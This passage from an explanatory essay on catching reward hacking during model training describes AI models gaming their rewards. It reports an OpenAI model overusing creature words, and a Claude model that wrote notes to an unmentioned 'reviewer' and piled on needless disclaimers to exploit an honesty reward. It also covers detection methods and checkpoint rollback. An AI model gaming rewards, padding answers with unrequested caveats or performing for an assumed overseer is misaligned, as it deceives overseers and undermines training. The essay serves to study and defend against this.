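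The habit also spread to responses written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion during training. This may be partly because OpenAI reused model-written responses as examples for later training, which created a feedback loop. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in such data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

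In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward from training and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to limit mentions of goblins.

Because the problem was how often goblins appeared, a search that judges responses one at a time would probably have missed it. A team could look for such habits by counting words and phrases at each checkpoint and running the comparison on any that become much more common.

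The comparison can mislead if responses with goblins also tend to be funnier, since the humor may be what raises the reward. A stricter test is to rewrite a response so that only the suspect feature changes, and score both versions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses such rewrites to train a model that proposes explanations for a reward model's preferences. The method starts from the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring responses, so nobody has to suspect a particular feature in advance.

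Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the two cases mentions a search for exploits in the reward signal before training. The cases are therefore evidence of what ordinary testing can miss, but they don't show that a thorough search would have failed.

### A plan for going back

These checks are useful only if the team can act on them, which requires checkpoints saved before the problem began, a rule for when to stop, and someone with the authority to apply it. If the team defines failure only after seeing a bad result, it will be under pressure to explain that result away, as OpenAI did with its testers' unease.

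Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, the company noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had encouraged this behavior, and resumed from a checkpoint from before the model learned it.

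Two months later, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month to rebuild its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking or broken instructions, and brought them back only after fixing them. But some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss a warning.

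A team that returns to an earlier checkpoint without fixing the reward model will probably see the same exploit again. After fixing the reward model, the team needs to repeat the search, because the earlier clean result applied to the old version.
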